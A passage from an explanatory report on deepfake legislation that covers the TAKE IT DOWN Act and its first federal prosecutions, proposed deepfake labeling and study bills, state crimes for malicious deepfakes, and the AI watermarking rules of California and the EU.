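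Minnesota has instead targeted the tools by banning "nudification" technology. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the ban in July 2026. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) condemned the apps but argued that xAI had a good case because the law was badly drafted.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress acted after students began using "nudify" tools on pictures of their classmates. One girl who testified was 14 when a classmate made explicit images of her. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025.

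The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers genuine intimate images and threats to publish. For a forgery of an adult, the image must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must either intend harm or cause it, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Because causing harm is enough, the Act closes the gap in Virginia's law. The office worker could be guilty without wishing the colleague any harm, provided that the post did harm them. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* gives the maximum sentence as two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

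The definition of a forgery includes images made with any software, but only if a reasonable person could not tell the result from an authentic picture. An obvious fake might therefore fall outside the law, even if it humiliated the victim.

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. They must now take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. According to the National Law Review, the duty covers most public services built around users' posts, as well as sites that regularly host nonconsensual intimate images. New York's law, by contrast, did not change platforms' immunity under Section 230.

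The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints. On 20 May the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It objected to their lack of a removal process, since the Act does not ban the tools themselves. In September the FTC was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

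Senator Cory Booker briefly delayed the Take It Down Act over vague language and criminal penalties that might reach too far, but relented under public pressure. The Act's removal rules have drawn more lasting criticism. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that no lawyer would advise risking $53,000 to keep a doubtful post online, so platforms would remove almost anything reported to them, including lawful images. People already abuse copyright takedown requests to get lawful material removed. Branum also doubted that the FTC had the staff or experience to regulate content moderation, though she approved of its insistence on simple reporting forms.

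Cruz answered critics mainly by pointing to results. When prosecutors won their first conviction, he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction* that large technology companies could no longer ignore the problem. But the man convicted had published images, so his case is not evidence of whether platforms remove too much. A better reply is that copies spread within hours, and a platform can restore a lawful post later. This justifies a short deadline for an obvious fake nude, but it is less persuasive for a news photograph, which may have lost its value by the time it is restored.

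### The first federal cases

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, in what prosecutors believed was the first conviction under the Act. The Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes a campaign against at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. Strahler made a video that appeared to show one of them having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also demanded that victims' mothers send him nude photographs of themselves, and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused.

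In September Strahler received 15 years in prison, Cole reported, but the sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children. The forgery offense can account for only a small part of it. Most of the harassment took place before the Act existed. The Act mainly added a charge for the fake images of adults, which no Ohio law specifically covered.

In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men. The Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one man posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and that the other posted 113 albums depicting about 50 women, some of them not public figures. In June, the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

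These were all large or persistent operations. Beck doubts that the Act will do much about isolated cases, such as a single fake made by a classmate or former boyfriend. The office worker's post could meet the federal definition, but prosecutors would have many more serious cases to pursue. The colleague would probably get more practical help from the 48-hour removal rule.

The Act does not let victims sue the person who made or shared an image. The DEFIANCE bill would give them that right in federal court. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and the Senate passed it again in January 2026, after Grok users flooded X with sexualized fakes of real people.

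## Labels, studies and general crimes: Congress and Massachusetts

Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act in June 2019. It would have covered nearly all deepfakes, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act six years later, which covers one kind. Other members of Congress asked only for reports and research, while a Massachusetts bill would have made it a crime to use a deepfake to commit another wrong.

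### A duty to label

Clarke's bill would have required people who made deepfakes for the internet to embed a digital watermark and add notices that viewers could see or hear. Langa quotes Ferraro's account of its targets, which included nonconsensual pornography, foreign interference in elections, incitement of violence, financial fraud and identity theft. The bill could cover all of these without a separate law against each kind of fake because the offense was leaving off the label.

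The bill reserved prison, for up to five years, for people who knowingly left off the label while trying, for example, to humiliate someone with a sexual fake, interfere in an election or commit fraud. The civil penalty was easier to incur. In U.S. Congress' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023), a later version of the bill, it was up to $150,000 per record, whatever the maker's motive. Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) noted that the original bill would also have let the people depicted sue.

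The 2023 version set out the labels in detail. A video with sound needed a spoken statement, a link or icon, and a written notice that stayed at the bottom of the picture throughout. An audio recording needed a spoken warning at the start and, if it ran longer than two minutes, another in each two-minute period after that.

Both versions exempted fakes that a reasonable person would not mistake for real events, such as parodies, historical reenactments and fictional films. They also exempted government employees acting for public safety or national security. Under the 2023 text, anyone unsure whether the rules applied could ask the Attorney General, who had 30 days to answer, which would have been too slow to help much with topical satire.

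The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the bill imposed severe penalties without defining its terms. Malwarebytes reported that the group asked what "humiliate" meant and whether humiliation required actual harm. The EFF also thought lawmakers had not shown that they could tell a malicious deepfake from satire. The parody exemption partly addresses the complaint about satire, because it depends on whether a reasonable viewer would be fooled rather than on the maker's motive. But the 2023 version still applied to believable fakes that tended to cause "embarrassment", and a good deal of political comedy does that.

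Adam Dodge pointed out that labels would also have done little for victims of pornographic deepfakes. Someone who posted a sexual deepfake with every required label would have complied with the bill. The 2023 text specified that a label did not make an otherwise illegal fake lawful, so the victim would have had to rely on another law, such as Virginia's.

Labels have a different weakness against fraud and election interference, because a person trying to deceive others has good reason to leave them off. In those cases, the bill would mainly have given prosecutors an additional charge to bring after the harm had occurred.

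LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) lists the original bill as having died in committee. Versions from 2021 and 2023 also expired without passing the House, according to BillTrack50 (2021) and BillTrack50 (2023).

### Reports, research and a prize

The study bills did much better. Congress enacted four of the proposals within sixteen months of Ferraro's survey, two of them by putting similar provisions in a defense bill.

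| Proposal | Who would do the work | Subject | How it became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report | Director of National Intelligence | Foreign governments' use of deepfakes | NDAA for fiscal 2020 |
| IOGAN Act | National Science Foundation; National Institute of Standards and Technology | Detection research and technical standards | Signed on 23 December 2020 |
| Deepfake Report Act | Department of Homeland Security | Deepfakes of all kinds | Similar report in the NDAA for fiscal 2021 |
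| Cyberexploitation bill | Department of Defense | Threats to service members | Similar study in the NDAA for fiscal 2021 |

The Deepfake Report Act shows why such bills were easier to pass. WilmerHale pointed out in July 2019 that the bill's definition of a forgery covered text as well as audio and video, and had no exception for parody. That would have been a serious fault in a criminal law, but here it only widened what the Department of Homeland Security had to report on.

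The requirement for an intelligence report became law first. Section 5709 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days, or until 17 June 2020, to report to the congressional intelligence committees. The report had to assess the capabilities of China and Russia, describe tools for detecting deepfakes, and recommend any new legal powers or money that the intelligence agencies needed. The main text had to be unclassified, but the section did not require the Director to publish it.

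Section 5709 also required the Director to notify the committees about foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections. In the copy published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, this duty arises only if the Director has credible information about a foreign deepfake and can also attribute it to a foreign government, affiliated entity or individual. The agencies would therefore not have to tell Congress about a fake spreading before an election if they had not yet traced it. WilmerHale described a broader duty to report every credible case, and to report again if the agencies could attribute it. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2024, no longer contains the annual updates that WilmerHale described, so Congress has apparently repealed them.

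Section 5724 created a prize competition for software that detects manipulated media automatically. WilmerHale put the limit at $5 million in total, while Malwarebytes gave it as $5 million a year.

The fiscal 2021 NDAA covered more than foreign governments' use of deepfakes. Ferraro wrote that Homeland Security would report every year for five years on deepfakes used for fraud, harm to vulnerable groups and civil rights violations. He read the last of these as a reference to nonconsensual pornography. The Pentagon's study would include deepfakes of service members and their families. Ferraro mentioned a scammer who reportedly used deepfakes to pose as an admiral and take almost $300,000 from a California widow. President Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

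Ferraro thought these reports could lead to regulation. Lee Tien, a senior lawyer at the EFF, lent that view some support. He welcomed the first set of provisions because they would give lawmakers a shared body of facts before they made policy, but he was not sure Congress would use those facts, saying "You can lead a horse to water". Malwarebytes said the study might cause delay, since members might not want to pass anything else until they had read it.

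Later events only weakly support Ferraro's prediction. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came more than four years later, in response to fake nudes of students. A report on Chinese and Russian capabilities had little to do with that problem. The Homeland Security reports were meant to cover such images and might have helped bring about the Act, but the victims' own accounts are a more obvious cause.

### Crimes committed with a deepfake

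In Massachusetts, Representative Jay Livingstone's *Bill H.3366* would have created a general crime. A person who made a deepfake to "facilitate criminal or tortious conduct", intending to distribute it, would have committed identity fraud. Tortious conduct is a civil wrong, such as defamation, for which the victim can sue. Knowingly distributing a deepfake for the same purpose would also have been an offense. The bill's definition of a deepfake did not mention AI, so a cheapfake could qualify.

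Senator Ben Sasse had introduced a similar federal bill, the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act, in 2018. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

Such a law may add little, since the underlying conduct is already illegal. Suppose the caller who defrauded the British energy firm in 2019 had cloned the chief executive's voice and telephoned a company in Boston instead. Taking money by impersonating someone was already a crime, and federal wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with a maximum of two and a half years and a $5,000 fine under H.3366. A prosecutor using the new offense would also have had to prove that the voice was a deepfake, which nobody established in the real case. The defense could have argued that a voice generated live on the telephone was not an "audiovisual record", since the bill's examples were photographs, films and recordings.

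H.3366 would have been more useful before any money changed hands. Someone who made the voice clone intending to send it out as part of a fraud would have committed the offense even if the fraud never went ahead. Attempt law covers some of these cases, but it usually requires the person to have come closer to committing the fraud.

The word "tortious" would have changed the law much more. If an employee posted a fake recording to ruin a manager's reputation, the manager could already sue for defamation. Under H.3366, the employee could also have gone to jail. This might have helped victims who could not afford a lawsuit, but it would have left prosecutors to decide which insulting videos were defamatory. The bill exempted speech protected by the state and federal constitutions, but courts would have had to protect that speech anyway, and the exemption did not help satirists work out what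 was protected.

Two other states enacted general crimes in 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* (2025) describes both.

| Element | Massachusetts H.3366 (not enacted) | Washington HB 1205 | Pennsylvania Act 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | 27 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
| Conduct | Creating or distributing | Using | Creating, distributing or helping someone else do so |
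| Purpose | To further a crime or tort | To defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or any other unlawful purpose | To defraud or injure |
| Knowledge that it is fake | Actual knowledge, for distributors | Knew or should have known | Knew or should have known |
| Maximum penalty | Two and a half years; $5,000 | 364 days; $5,000 | Five years and $10,000, or seven years and $15,000 for fraud, coercion or theft |
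| Protected speech | Whatever the constitutions protect | Matters of public interest, including politics, news and history | Satire and matters of public interest |

Pennsylvania's law would matter most in the Boston example because it makes voice-clone fraud a felony in its own right. Washington's offense is only a gross misdemeanor, so a prosecutor there would probably rely more on charges of theft or identity theft. Washington's law is mainly useful against harassment. Someone who sends an ex-partner a fake recording to frighten them may not have taken money or made anything sexual, and laws on elections or pornography would not apply.

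Pennsylvania also allows a disclaimer as a defense. This does no harm in fraud cases, because a caller who discloses that the voice is fake is unlikely to get any money. A fake with a disclaimer can still humiliate someone, but Pennsylvania has separate laws on AI-generated sexual imagery.

Massachusetts never enacted the crime Livingstone proposed. The history in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against deep fakes* (2019) ends with a study order on 12 November 2020, which nominally sends a bill for further examination but usually kills it. Livingstone's next attempt, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against deep fakes* (2021), also ended with a study order, in June 2022.

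Livingstone had proposed a new crime, but by 2023 was asking for a task force to study deepfakes. A committee endorsed the idea the following February in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a task force on the use of deepfake* (2024). The eleven members would have included the attorney general and the head of the state's ACLU, or people they chose, and would have had until 1 January 2025 to report. In January 2025 Livingstone proposed a form of disclosure in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act regulating provenance regarding artificial intelligence* (2025). Provenance is a piece of media's history, including where it came from and how people have changed it.

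### Labels built into AI tools

Clarke's bill put the duty to label a deepfake mainly on the person who made it. California now puts that duty on the companies that supply the AI, which is more practical because there are far fewer companies than users and most of the companies don't want to deceive anyone.

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024, and it took effect at the start of August 2026, seven months later than first planned. It requires companies to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The data must identify the company, the system and the date, and must be very hard to remove.

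Gonzalez reported on 18 August that compliance was difficult from the start (*California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, 2026). The original Act required each company to offer a free tool for checking whether its system had made or altered a file. On 30 September California replaced this requirement with one for a "disclosure verification tool", as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. A company can now use another firm's tool to comply, and the tool can ignore minor changes such as cropping.

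The September amendment, SB 1000, took effect immediately. It extended the law to AI systems with fewer than a million monthly users but removed the requirement to offer users a visible label, so the mark is invisible to somebody scrolling through a feed. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reported that from 1 January 2027 large social media platforms must give users a way to see the data. The law's rules for phones and cameras begin in 2028 and concern authentic recordings, whose provenance the device will store when it captures them.

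A hidden mark avoids one fault that Judge Mendez found in California's election law, because it does not cover the screen or spoil a joke. But it identifies only media from systems that add it, so the slowed Pelosi video, for example, would carry no mark. A person with a modified copy of an AI model might also disable the marking. If a company knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, SB 1000 requires it to cut off the licensee or send a warning within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Companies do not have to look for violations.

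The European Union requires visible labels on deepfakes and hidden, machine-readable marks on AI-generated media. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* adds that nobody has to label or mark older material.

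AI systems already on the European market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. European lawmakers accepted Dodge's point in practice by not leaving such images to the labeling rules.

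New York has a much narrower rule. Since June 2026, advertisers have had to label AI-generated people who appear in place of actors, the Associated Press reported in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026).

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has also considered stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters failed to get a similar measure into the NDAA later that year. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

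The consumer group Public Citizen urged senators to reject any override of state AI laws, arguing that no other AI statutes protected consumers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now provides some federal protection but does not cover election deepfakes, voice-clone fraud or labels.

An override directed at AI regulation would clearly threaten California's Transparency Act, which regulates companies that produce AI systems. Texas's election offense would be safer, because its definition does not mention AI and it punishes people for what they do with a video. Broad definitions made some of the 2019 proposals hard to apply, but they could help similar laws survive an override.

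The disagreement between California and the federal government was still growing in late 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a meeting at the end of September at which the heads of leading AI companies endorsed President Trump's preference for self-regulation. Governor Newsom was then deciding which of the legislature's new AI bills to sign.
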